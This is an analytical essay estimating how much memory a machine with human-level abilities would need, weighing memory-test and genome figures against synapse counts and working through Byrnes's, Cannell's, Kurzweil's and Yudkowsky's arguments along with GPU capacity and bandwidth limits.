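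Somebody who did keep all of it, at 10 bits a second for 70 years of waking life, would store about 1.8 gigabytes. Zheng told Scientific American that, by her and Meister's calculation, a lifetime's learning would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive. Some of the rates they collected are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. At 50 bits a second, the lifetime total would be about 9 gigabytes. If these rates cover everything people learn, even perfect retention would take gigabytes at most.

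### Photographic memory and Kim Peek

People with photographic memories, if they exist, would exceed these rates. Zheng and Meister doubt that such people exist, partly because they ought to win every memory contest. They discuss one report of a woman who could combine two patterns of 10,000 dots, shown to different eyes on different days, to see a hidden figure. She had viewed each pattern for two minutes, which implies a rate of about 80 to 100 bits a second. No later study has supported the finding. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have learned 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits a second.

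Popular accounts credit the American savant Kim Peek, who helped inspire the film *Rain Man*, with knowing about 9,000 books by heart. If each book had 100,000 words of five characters, at one bit per character, the books would contain 4.5 × 10^9 bits in total, or about 560 megabytes. That is four and a half times Landauer's estimate of everything an adult has learned.

At 10 bits a second, Peek would have needed about 21 years of 16-hour days to take in that much text. Either he learned much faster than the people in Zheng and Meister's survey, or he did not know all 9,000 books word for word. The figure of 9,000 comes from accounts of his life, not a controlled experiment, so it is weak evidence against the usual rates. Even if it is accurate, the books would fit in well under a gigabyte.

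### What the tests miss

Recall tests measure physical skills poorly. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person acquires by learning to ride a bicycle. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that Zheng and Meister's figure has the same gap. A person turning one face of a Rubik's cube chooses among a few possible moves, and only that choice counts towards the 10 bits a second. The person must also position the fingers, steady the cube and correct the movement by touch. The brain has to store how to do all this, but nobody has a good estimate of how many bits that takes.

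Part of a skill also depends on the body. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into somebody else would not make them a pianist, because the activity has to match the new player's hands, muscles and senses. A machine with a different body would have to learn its own version of the skill. A machine that only reviews scientific papers, like the one in Carlsmith's example, might not need the skill.

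The estimate may also miss perceptual learning, because people may learn from what they see without being able to report it. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* found that unfamiliar objects seen about three weeks earlier still influenced people's judgements, although they had difficulty recalling the earlier experience. Recognition tests detect some of this knowledge, but a test of conscious recall would miss it.

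Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds very little. Kittens raised among vertical stripes, for example, see edges within about 20 degrees of vertical instead of at every angle. Even if a kitten's visual system adapts perfectly, narrowing the range from 180 degrees to 40 supplies only about two bits. Other general properties of what animals see, such as the mix of colours, also add little, because a few numbers can describe them and they are much the same across the visual field. The brain may make the same adjustment in thousands of places, but the redundant copies would add nothing to stored content.

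This argument works well for general statistics but less well for detailed perceptual knowledge, such as the ability to tell thousands of faces or voices apart, which no short list of numbers can describe. The eyes also supply far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at up to 100 megabits a second. If the brain permanently kept one in every million bits arriving at that rate, it would accumulate about 18 gigabytes over 70 years, nearly 150 times Landauer's figure. No direct evidence shows that it keeps this much, but tests of what people remember cannot rule it out.

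### The genome as a ceiling on inherited information

Memory tests also miss anything that people never had to learn. Landauer subtracted the control group's score from the test group's, which removes the abilities that both groups were born with. A machine built from scratch might need some equivalent of those abilities.

The size of the human genome limits how much of this information people can inherit through DNA. The genome is about 3.1 billion chemical letters long. There are four possible letters, so each takes at most two bits, and the whole sequence takes at most 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or about 775 megabytes. Each person has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little.

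A mind probably needs far less inherited information than this ceiling of 775 megabytes, which includes long stretches of repeated sequence and the instructions for building the liver and bones. Adding the full amount to Landauer's 125 megabytes still gives only 0.9 gigabytes. Replacing the 125 megabytes with the 370 that a person would learn without any forgetting raises the total to about 1.15 gigabytes.

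This ceiling applies to stored content, not to the memory a machine needs while running, because the machine might first have to expand its inherited part into something much larger.

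## The case that redundancy cuts the requirement to gigabytes

The brain's synapses can hold about 59 terabytes, while memory tests suggest that an adult has learned a gigabyte or less. The capacity is about 470,000 times Landauer's 125 megabytes. Several authors conclude that a machine with human abilities would need memory on the smaller scale, because most of the brain's storage is redundant. Their argument needs three premises:

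1. A machine needs the information a brain has learned, and not a record of the tissue that holds it.
2. After compression, that information takes up far less space than the number of synapses suggests.
3. The brain has so many synapses because of biological constraints, such as unreliable cells, that a computer does not share.

The argument fails without the premise about biological constraints. A computer that makes no errors can delete the backup copies of a file, but if several processors are reading the copies at the same time, deleting any of them will slow the machine down.

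The premise about tissue has the best support. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that a laptop can multiply numbers directly, or it can get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator, which means keeping track of thousands of transistors and wires. Byrnes also quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. Byrnes suggests that a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Chess is a narrow task, though, and Christiano thought it unclear how much more of the brain is needed to do science. The premise also doesn't apply to brain emulation, which by definition has to record the tissue.

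### Discounts on the synapse count

Merkle made an early version of the argument in 1988, when he rejected synapse counts because the brain is "highly redundant and not well understood". He wrote that the great number of synapses doesn't show that all of them contribute to memory. He did not estimate how redundant the brain is, but replaced the synapse count with Landauer's measurement of 10^9 bits. The synapse counts he cited ran from 10^13 to 10^15, so Landauer's figure amounts to between one bit per 10,000 synapses and one bit per million.

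Merkle concluded that people could build a device with human skills "with little more hardware than we now have", if they knew how to organise it. This goes further than his evidence, because Landauer had estimated how much information human memory contains, not how much it can hold. The gap between 10^9 bits and the synapse count could mean that the brain stores everything many times over, that most of its capacity is empty, or that most synapses process information rather than store it. A machine could do without the duplicates and empty space, but it might need some equivalent of the processing synapses.

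In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists Collins and Jin (2006) give a figure for how much redundancy reduces storage capacity. They wanted to know whether the brain could reserve a neuron, or a small group of neurons, for each person it recognises, which depends partly on how many synapses it takes to store what somebody knows about a person. They start from earlier estimates of 5 to 10 bits per synapse, which include both the synapse's strength and which neurons it connects. They then divide by ten as a "plausible allowance for redundancy", which leaves about one bit per synapse.

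Even after this reduction, their total is 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, about twice the 59 terabytes that synaptic strengths could hold without any reduction. Their total is higher mainly because they assume 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, or 10^15 synapses in all. Using the better count of 10^14 synapses lowers it to 12.5 terabytes. With that count and 5 to 10 bits per synapse, they would have had to divide by between 6,000 and 12,500 to reach 10 gigabytes.

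Collins and Jin explain why a physical memory should be substantially larger than its compressed content, though they don't derive the factor of ten. Ideally compressed information is difficult to compute with. Ideal compression also requires knowing how likely each possible experience is, which nobody lives long enough to learn. Redundancy also makes a system robust. A computer built from reliable parts can avoid much of the extra memory that robustness requires, but it has the same difficulty computing with compressed information.

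A simulation by the physicist John Hopfield shows that noisy cells are not the only cause of lost capacity. He simulated a memory with 1,000 neurons and just under a million two-state synapses. Each memory described a person by 50 properties with 20 possible values each, which takes 216 bits. The synapses had room for at most about 4,500 such memories, but recall became noticeably worse at about 250. The network had no biological cells, but its memories shared synapses and interfered with one another. A program could store the same 250 memories as a list of 54,000 bits, but it would need another way to complete a memory from a few of its parts, which the network already does.

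### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has published three figures, each based on a different unit. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives one for the connections between neurons and another for what he calls functional memory. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) gives the lowest figure.

| Book | Unit | Number of units | Bits per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
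| *The Singularity Is Near* | Connection between neurons | 10^14 | 10,000 | 125 petabytes |
| *The Singularity Is Near* | Chunk of knowledge | 10^7 | 1 million | 1.25 terabytes |
| *How to Create a Mind* | Pattern recogniser | 300 million | about 530 | 20 gigabytes |

Most of the fall happens in the 2005 book, where changing the unit reduces the total by a factor of 100,000. The later book reduces it by a further factor of about 60.

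The figure for connections is so high because Kurzweil allows 10,000 bits for each one, to cover the pattern of connections, the concentrations of signalling chemicals and the shapes of the cells' branches. That is about 2,000 times the 4.7 bits that researchers derived from synapse sizes.

Kurzweil estimates functional memory by counting the chunks of knowledge an expert has mastered, which he puts at about 100,000 in a variety of fields. A chess master knows around 100,000 board positions, for example, and Shakespeare used 29,000 words with close to 100,000 meanings. If professional knowledge is as little as 1% of everything a person knows, the total is 10 million chunks. He then allows a million bits for each chunk, based on his experience designing systems that store such knowledge.

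The million bits per chunk is the weakest part of this estimate, because the size of a chunk in one of Kurzweil's systems depends on how he built the system. In one example, Collins and Jin allow an average of 10,000 bits for each remembered item, such as a person's face, name and life story. At that size, 10 million chunks would take 12.5 gigabytes. At the 300 bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for the meaning of a word, they would take 375 megabytes. The total can therefore be in megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes, depending on the assumed size of a chunk.

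By 2012 Kurzweil had moved to basing his case on a repeated unit of brain structure. In the Fortune interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he described the neocortex as a module of roughly 100 neurons, repeated about 300 million times. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. Some might recognise the strokes of a letter, and others the letter or the whole word. He said they all run the same algorithm, and acknowledged that this "runs counter to the spirit of a lot of neuroscience".

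On the book's website, *About The Author* gives Kurzweil's estimate of the memory this design needs as about 20 billion bytes. That is 67 bytes for each of the 300 million recognisers. Identifying one recogniser among 300 million takes 29 bits, which fit into four bytes. If the strength of a connection takes one more byte, each recogniser has room for 13 connections. The neocortex has about 470,000 synapses per recogniser, so the estimate comes to roughly 0.001 bits per synapse.

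The estimate reaches 20 gigabytes only if a short record can replace everything inside a module. If the modules all run the same algorithm, a computer needs only one copy of the program, but it still has to store what each module has learned. According to John Walker's review of the book on Fourmilab, the genome seems to direct the wiring inside a module, while training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which would therefore differ from one module to the next. A hundred neurons have 9,900 possible connections. If a tenth of these exist and each strength takes 4.7 bits, the strengths take about 580 bytes per module, or 175 gigabytes for the whole neocortex.

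Some brain regions do allow this kind of replacement. Kurzweil describes neuroscientist Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing, which reproduces each region's transformations without simulating individual neurons and can pick out one speaker from background noise. Watts could work out what these regions do from detailed studies of their cells, but a short substitute is much harder to find for a region whose function is to hold millions of separate facts.

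### Byrnes's comparison with a language model

Byrnes gives the most explicit estimate. He asks how much memory a computer would need to run a system that could invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann. His starting point is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gets from there to the brain as follows:

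| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Store GPT-3 at four bytes per parameter | 700 gigabytes |
| Compress it with a minor loss of performance | 100 gigabytes |
| Divide by 100, because a person knows far less of the same kind of material | 1 gigabyte |
| Multiply by 10, because this material occupies about a tenth of the cortex | 10 gigabytes |
| Divide by 10^14 synapses | about 0.001 bits per synapse |

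The figure of a tenth comes from brain scans and from studies of people with brain damage, which show roughly where the cortex stores different kinds of information. Byrnes's tenth includes parts of the temporal lobe, the prefrontal cortex and a few other areas that deal with language and general knowledge. He says "at least" a tenth because almost every part of the cortex probably holds some information that a language model also contains. The factor of 100 is his guess at how much more information GPT-3 holds than any person does on subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. He says he is open to arguments that it is "way off".

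Byrnes leaves out the cerebellum because he thinks it mainly compensates for slow nerve signals. Other areas outside the cortex also store relevant knowledge, but he considers them comparatively small. The estimate covers all the information a brain has learned, wherever it is stored, so it would still apply if the brain kept some memories in gene activity instead of synapses.

As a cross-check, Byrnes points out that someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years, awake and asleep, would accumulate 10 gigabytes. He thinks this rate is, if anything, too high. It is 50 times the rate that Landauer found in memory experiments, so 10 gigabytes is generous if those experiments capture most of what people learn. But the experiments could have missed a large store of skills or perceptual knowledge.

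He answers that possibility by pointing to other artificial networks. Researchers have built models that recognise speech, produce speech, pick out objects in images and control robots, all at least decently, and Byrnes believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte. He asks what all the information in the cortex would be if it held hundreds or thousands of gigabytes. That is a good question, but "decently" is a lower standard than human performance. A model that controls a robot arm adequately doesn't show how much memory a pianist's skill takes.

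### Why there would be a thousand synapses per bit

If the estimate is right, the brain uses about a thousand synapses to store each bit. Byrnes offers an explanation for one part of the brain, the primary visual cortex. He thinks it consists of hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling a tiny patch of the visual field. Many artificial vision networks learn one set of parameters for detecting edges and apply it everywhere in the image, but each column would have to learn to detect edges for itself. The brain would therefore store nearly the same information hundreds of thousands of times.

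This explanation can't account for much of the surplus on its own. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, so removing all its synapses would still leave 82% of the total. He says he has no comparably tidy explanation for most of the rest.

Byrnes suggests several other causes. Synapses process information as well as store it, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Some synapses may be part of an inborn framework and store nothing learned, though he thinks this changes the total by less than a factor of two. In the discussion below his post, he adds that ten neighbouring synapses may work together as one connection, and ten neighbouring groups of neurons may share a single task, which together would account for a factor of 100. He says he is hazy on the details.

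Byrnes also quotes a contributor called AI_WAIFU, who thinks brains contain 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models. On this view, the extra synapses help people learn from less data, and make up for a small energy supply and for neurons that misfire and die.

Only some of these explanations support the premise that a computer can do without the surplus. A computer has reliable parts, and it can use one set of edge-detecting parameters for every part of an image. It can also read the same stored bit 1,000 times, but a machine that has to think at human speed may not have time to. If the surplus helps the brain learn from less data, a machine's designers would want to keep it.

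### Whether the comparison assumes its conclusion

One reader told Byrnes that his comparison was "essentially assuming the conclusion". The reader thought Byrnes had assumed that a language model from 2022 already had all the capacity needed for human-level language ability. The reader considered the hardest part of the question to be how much capacity people's abilities require.

Byrnes later made the same charge against the reader, who had said that a lot of capacity appeared to be important. A memory chip that stores each bit in three cells to correct errors holds only a third as many bits as it has cells. Anyone who estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each could hold is assuming that the brain does nothing similar.

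The objection to Byrnes is partly right. His calculation compares amounts of knowledge, so GPT-3 doesn't have to be as intelligent as a person, but the calculation does assume that a person's knowledge is of the same kind as GPT-3's and no harder to compress. A beekeeper also knows how a swarm sounds and how to lift a frame without crushing any bees, and a text model may have no equivalent of this knowledge. Byrnes's method gives 100 gigabytes for the whole cortex if GPT-3 stores only ten times as much as a person does in the language areas, and a terabyte if it stores the same amount.

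Some independent evidence supports Byrnes. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated, without using a language model, that an adult's knowledge of English takes about 1.5 megabytes. Byrnes allows a gigabyte, more than 600 times as much, for language and general knowledge together.

Jacob Cannell, who has also written about AGI's hardware requirements, read a draft and raised a related objection. According to Byrnes, who warns that he may be oversimplifying, Cannell finds it implausible that GPT-3 has 100 times the linguistic information of an adult when people are more capable. Byrnes replies that people's main advantage is that they can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which he attributes to differences in how brains and language models learn rather than to a larger store of information.

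He acknowledges that people might instead work things out using general methods learned from varied experience. He thinks this is partly true but mostly wrong, and he doesn't give his reasons. The disagreement matters because learned methods take up memory, and a comparison based on vocabulary and facts would leave them out.

### The corrections of June 2024

Byrnes published two corrections in June 2024. He made the first after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek and the memory performer Solomon Shereshevsky. Byrnes estimated that the text of Peek's 9,000 books might take about 3 gigabytes after compression. That is less than Byrnes's original limit of 10 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which compress badly, and Byrnes did not know whether Peek had stored words or images of the pages. Byrnes called his original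 limit "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes, which is about 0.008 bits per synapse.

The new limit leaves room for crude images. A hundred gigabytes spread over 9,000 books of 300 pages each is 37 kilobytes a page, about enough for a compressed black-and-white scan.

Byrnes did not change his main conclusion, explaining that he had already allowed for errors of this size. He had given a 75% chance that a gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card on sale in January 2023, could run a human-level system at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming computer from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better. However, the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge but not 100.

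The memory a system needs to keep track of what it is currently doing could be a problem even at the lower figure. Byrnes expects this running memory to take comparatively little space because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons, but one byte per neuron comes to 20 gigabytes, twice his estimate for everything a person has learned. Together they would take 30 gigabytes, more than the card can hold. A machine that doesn't imitate individual neurons might need much less running memory, but then the amount couldn't be estimated from the number of neurons.

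In his second correction, Byrnes distinguished capacity from content, having come to think that spare capacity helps a system learn. He pictures the cortex as holding one main model of the world and a vast number of other hypotheses. Almost all of these are false, but the cortex tracks how likely each one is in case evidence for it builds up. He thinks this would explain why training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start. Researchers can discard the record of failed hypotheses once training is over.

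This would make the surplus useful to any system that learns, biological or artificial. Byrnes regards continuous learning as "absolutely critical for real AGI", so the kind of machine he has in mind could not permanently discard the record. He guesses, without offering a measurement, that less than 1% of the brain's signals involve updating these hypotheses and that the other 99% could use a much smaller, compressed store. He lists the most likely ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, and the third is that his memory argument is "deeply confused" and a machine would need 10 to 100 terabytes.

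### A home computer from 1995

The lowest estimate comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. He said a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the best that human programmers could ever achieve was AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

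A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated for a machine to do what people do with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes save memory by recomputing things instead of storing them, but he thinks a 286 is probably too slow for this. He also mentions the objection that a 286 could not process video. A feed of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second delivers about 9 million pixels a second, and a 286 runs at roughly 10 million cycles a second, so it could not carry out even a few operations on each pixel.

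Measurements of human memory support the hunch but don't prove it. Sixteen megabytes would easily hold Mollica and Piantadosi's 1.5 megabytes for English, but it is only about an eighth of Landauer's estimate for everything an adult has learned. Merkle thought Landauer's estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, though. If it is ten times too high, the real figure is 12.5 megabytes, which would just fit.

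The 16-megabyte limit applies only to the 286. A typical home computer in 1995 also had about 16 megabytes of memory, but its processor could address up to 4 gigabytes. Its hard disk held several hundred megabytes, enough for Landauer's 125. Reading all 125 megabytes at a few megabytes a second would take most of a minute, so the program would have to find the few facts it needed without searching the rest. Yudkowsky thought programmers might take a hundred years, or a thousand, to get fairly close to a system that ran on such a machine.

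## The case that the extra capacity is needed for speed and learning

A person's knowledge might compress to a few gigabytes and still need far more memory in use. The ideal compressed size doesn't reflect how long decompression takes, but a mind has to answer within a fraction of a second and keep learning. If the brain's surplus synapses help with speed or learning, a machine with human abilities might need something equivalent. Its running memory could then be closer to the terabytes estimated from synapse counts than to the gigabytes of compressed knowledge.

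Jacob Cannell argues for this view in the discussion below *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He agrees with Byrnes that the brain's true information capacity is probably much smaller than 10^14 bytes. But he thinks we can't infer the size of a good circuit from this, because circuits that save time and energy "are never also efficient in terms of information compression". His post *Brain Efficiency* treats energy, speed, circuit size and the amount of data needed for learning as separate measures, so a brain could do well on some and badly on others.

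### Small memory, slow answers

Cannell's example is the neural radiance field, a small network that stores a three-dimensional scene. Given a point in space, the network calculates the colour and density there. It is very compact, but it uses all its parameters for every point. Alternatively, a program can divide the scene into cells and store the contents of each one. It can then find the cell it needs by following the branches of a tree, or almost directly with a hash table, which calculates an item's storage address from its label.

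Suppose the network has a million one-byte parameters and the tree has a billion one-byte cells. The tree takes a thousand times as much memory, but it looks up a point in 30 steps, while the network needs a million multiplications. Drawing one image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 100 points along each line of sight, requires looking up about 31 million points. With the network, this would take an RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, about three-quarters of a second. The tree needs fewer than a billion steps for the whole image.

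Cannell calls such trade-offs "foundational and unavoidable". They are common, but "unavoidable" is too strong. If somebody compresses an encyclopaedia as one long file, a reader may have to unpack most of it to reach one article. Compressing each article separately lets the reader unpack only the one they want, and it takes only a little more space, nowhere near a thousand times as much. Cannell's examples don't show whether human knowledge resembles this case.

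### Recall from any starting point

Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware capacity than it needs to store its contents.

A catalogue shows how flexible recall could use up so much space. Suppose a memory holds a million descriptions like those in Hopfield's simulation, each recording 50 properties of a person in 216 bits. To find people quickly from any single property, the memory could list each person under each of their 50 properties. Identifying one person among a million takes 20 bits, so these lists use 1,000 bits per person. Listing each person under every pair of their properties takes 24,500 bits per person, and listing them under every set of three takes 392,000 bits, about 1,800 times the size of the description. The lists add no stored content, because a program could rebuild them all from the descriptions.

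One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that something like this happens in the brain. The reader argued that the brain's purpose is to guide behaviour, and that preparing information for later use may unavoidably multiply the amount stored, as it does in many standard computer algorithms. Byrnes replied that every example he could think of had a counterpart in language models or in other systems smaller than a gigabyte.

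Extra copies can also speed up a search. *Memory Without Organization* (Landauer, 1975) described a memory that stores items without regard to their meaning and searches outwards from a starting point in an expanding sphere. On average, the search would cover half the space before finding a fact stored once in a random place, but only a thousandth of the space if 999 copies were scattered at random.

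A computer may be fast enough to do without these aids. The descriptions of all one million people take up only 27 megabytes, which an RTX 4090 can read in 27 microseconds. Neurons take around a millisecond to fire, so a brain that has to answer in half a second can take only a few hundred steps in a row. Landauer's ratio may therefore reflect the extra capacity that slow hardware needs for flexible recall. His conjecture would raise a machine's memory requirement only if the machine held too much to search in the time available.

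### Copies for processors that work at the same time

A computer engineer who designs hardware for running AI models raised a different objection to Byrnes's figure. A brain or machine applies some methods, such as edge detection in Byrnes's example, to every part of an image. The engineer agreed that one copy of such a method is enough on a disk, but said that processing a whole image in real time requires many processors working at once, each with its own copy close by.

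This is true of real chips, but a chip needs only one copy per processor, and each processor can handle many patches in turn. Suppose the method takes one megabyte to store and the image has 200,000 patches. A brain with a separate copy for each patch would need 200 gigabytes. If a chip has 100 processors and each takes 10 microseconds per patch, the chip can process an image in 20 milliseconds, or 50 images a second, with 100 megabytes of copies.

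The engineer also estimated the hardware for a whole brain, assuming 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, or 68 terabytes in total. Seventeen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre cards would be fast enough if they ran at peak arithmetic speed, and the engineer allowed up to 48 because real programs never reach the peak. But 48 cards hold only 3.84 terabytes. Holding all the connections would take about 960 cards, costing about $24 million, so memory determines the number of cards needed.

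Byrnes objected that this assumes a machine would have to imitate the brain connection by connection. In one theory he cites, the brain represents each thing by a random set of active neurons from a large pool. A computer could use a serial number instead. If a thing corresponded to 200 active neurons out of 10,000, listing them would take 2,800 bits, while a serial number that distinguishes a million things takes 20. Serial numbers don't show which things are similar, as overlapping sets of neurons can, so a program would have to get that information in some other way. The engineer conceded that a machine probably wouldn't need exactly 68 terabytes, but still thought that one gaming card would be too small.

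### How often a machine can read its memory

Bandwidth limits how much of its memory a machine can read for each thought. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint on the hardware needed to emulate a brain, gives a bandwidth of about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second for the H100 and 10^12 for the RTX 4090. The H100 dates from 2022, so the last column is for a hypothetical card about six times as fast.

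| Size of memory | RTX 4090 (1 terabyte a second) | H100 (3.35 terabytes a second) | Faster card (20 terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 100 times a second | 335 times a second | 2,000 times a second |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 times a second | 33 times a second | 200 times a second |
| 100 terabytes | once in 100 seconds | once in 30 seconds | once in 5 seconds |

The table covers only bandwidth. An RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so neither could fit the second memory, let alone the third.

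Byrnes thinks that reading the whole memory 100 times a second is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, though he admits he has no tight argument for this. At his later limit of 100 gigabytes, one card could read the whole memory only ten times a second, or about three times during a 0.3-second thought. At 100 terabytes, one card would be far too slow if every thought required reading the whole memory.

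Using more cards solves the bandwidth problem, because each card reads its own share. The RTX 4090 and the H100 both take 24 milliseconds to read everything they can hold, so any group of them large enough to hold 100 terabytes can read all of it about 42 times a second. Holding that much takes about 1,250 H100s or 4,200 RTX 4090s. The cards would also have to exchange signals, which would slow them down.

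Cannell calculates that a network of 10^14 synapses would need 100 RTX 4090s. He assumes 10^14 operations a second, each requiring one byte of memory traffic, for a total of 10^14 bytes a second. The cards supply that bandwidth but together hold only 2.4 terabytes, or about a fifth of a bit per synapse. Storing one byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, about 40 times as much.

*The Dimensionality Gap* estimates a much higher bandwidth, about 4.8 × 10^15 bytes a second, or 1,400 times what one H100 provides. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 connections each, one spike a second and 8 bytes per update. This assumes every neuron has as many connections as a cortical neuron, for a total of 6 × 10^14. With 10^14 connections, the requirement falls to the bandwidth of about 240 H100s, or 24 if neurons fire once every ten seconds. However, GPUs reach only 1 to 10% of their peak bandwidth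 when the data are scattered across memory, as a neuron's targets usually are, according to the preprint. Allowing for that, the requirement could be anywhere from 240 to 24,000 H100s. The calculation is for emulating a brain, and the preprint does not claim that other kinds of AI need brain-like hardware.

Bandwidth has lagged behind arithmetic because a flat chip computes with its whole area but receives data across its edges, according to a comment on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI*. Doubling the length of the chip's sides quadruples the room for arithmetic but only doubles the room for connections. According to the same comment, several start-ups tried to avoid the problem by building much more memory into the chip itself, but this hasn't worked so far.

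A data centre can partly avoid this limit by running many copies of the same system. If 100 copies share their parameters, each card can read a parameter once and use it in 100 calculations. Someone running a single system at home doesn't get this benefit. A data centre would lose it too if each copy kept learning from its own experience, because the copies would no longer have the same parameters.

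### Memories that stay dormant

Byrnes doubts that people consult their whole memory for each thought. He imagines Alice showing Bob a painting that resembles a drawing she made of him in eighth grade. Bob sees the resemblance only after she mentions the drawing. If his brain had been checking everything he knew against the painting several times a second, he would not have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most memories are dormant at any moment and become active only if they were in use recently or if another active thought points to them.

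This is good evidence that a mind can work with much less bandwidth than the table suggests. It doesn't reduce the amount of memory needed, since the drawing has to be stored somewhere before Alice mentions it. A machine could keep dormant memories on cheaper, slower storage if it could fetch them in time.

Dormancy also fits Cannell's picture of a large, sparse store better than it fits Byrnes's comparison with a language model. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), so a version compressed to 100 gigabytes would have to read all 100 each time. Byrnes bases his low memory figure on the size of a compact model like this, but his confidence about bandwidth rests partly on most of the memory going unread. A machine with both advantages would need to store knowledge in a form that is compact and can also be read in small pieces. The encyclopaedia compressed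 by article shows that this is possible for text.

The difficulty hardly matters at 10 gigabytes, because an RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times a second, but it could matter at 100 gigabytes and above.

### Whether the extra synapses save computation

Byrnes's estimates imply that the language areas of the cortex use ten times as many operations for a thought as GPT-3 uses to process one token and learn from it. This is the opposite of what we should expect if the brain uses extra synapses to save computation, because those areas would then need far fewer operations than a compact language model. Byrnes assumes that the cortex performs 10^14 operations a second, that a tenth of them serve language and general knowledge, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^12 operations. His figure for GPT-3 is 3 × 10^11 operations per token, and he considers processing a token vaguely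 comparable to having a thought.

The factor of ten is not robust. GPT-3 performs a multiplication and an addition for each of its 175 billion parameters, so it needs 3.5 × 10^11 operations to process a token. Learning from the token adds about twice that number, for a total of roughly 10^12, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Cannell's own count is 0.8 × 10^12 for GPT-3 and between 0.3 and 3 × 10^12 for the cortex. He concludes that the two are about equal, within the uncertainty.

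The comparison also depends on Byrnes's figure for the cortex, which he describes as a very conservative upper limit. He says that if the brain's storage does save computation, the true figure must be much lower, and that this would only strengthen his main conclusion. It would strengthen the part about processing speed, but if the brain gets by with 10^13 operations a second *because* its memory is so large, a machine with a compact memory would need more. An RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, so it would be fast enough only if compact memory multiplied the requirement by no more than about eight.

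Cannell thinks the comparison with GPT-3 is sound because the model and the language areas compute mostly the same thing. He quotes *The neural architecture of language*, which found that the best language models could predict people's brain responses to language about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex works exactly like a convolutional network, which uses one set of edge detectors everywhere, but scientists have only invented networks without this sharing. The scientists would find similar features in similar layers and conclude that the brain worked like their networks, but they would be wrong about the sharing, which determines how much memory the method needs.

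The extra synapses might instead save energy. Cannell says the brain's language areas use many orders of magnitude less energy than GPT-3 does for the same task. Byrnes considers this irrelevant to a machine. A brain runs on 20 watts, and a computer that used a thousand times as much would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If synapses are plentiful because energy was scarce during evolution, a machine's owner could pay for the extra electricity instead.

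### Room for ideas that are probably wrong

The argument from learning is harder to answer. Cannell points out that a child learns a language from perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 needed, and elsewhere he puts the difference at nearly a thousandfold. In artificial networks, a larger model can learn more from each example, so a designer can make up for scarce data by adding parameters. He writes that a brain can add synapses fairly easily but has limited time to gather data. GPT-3's builders had plenty of text but limited memory.

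By the standards of language models, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives. The usual rule for making the best use of a training budget calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, it should see 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 30 million years at three tokens a second for 16 hours a day. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reports that the researcher Carl Shulman has used this kind of argument to explain why people train for so little time compared with language models. Byrnes sees some truth in it, but he doubts that the brain's effective capacity is that large or that the rule applies to the cortex even approximately.

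His own later explanation was that spare capacity keeps track of many unlikely hypotheses, which could make capacity exceed content by a huge factor. Suppose a learner starts with a billion equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. If each observation doubles the odds on the true one, it reaches even odds after 30 observations and a thousand to one after 40. Keeping a one-byte score for every hypothesis takes a gigabyte. Once the learner has its answer, it can discard the scores and keep only the 30 bits needed to identify the true hypothesis.

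A learner that keeps only the thousand most promising hypotheses saves nearly all that memory, but it will probably discard the true one before the evidence builds up. It could instead store the 40 observations and test every hypothesis later. That takes very little memory, but testing a billion hypotheses against 40 observations requires 40 billion checks, so saving memory again means doing more computation.

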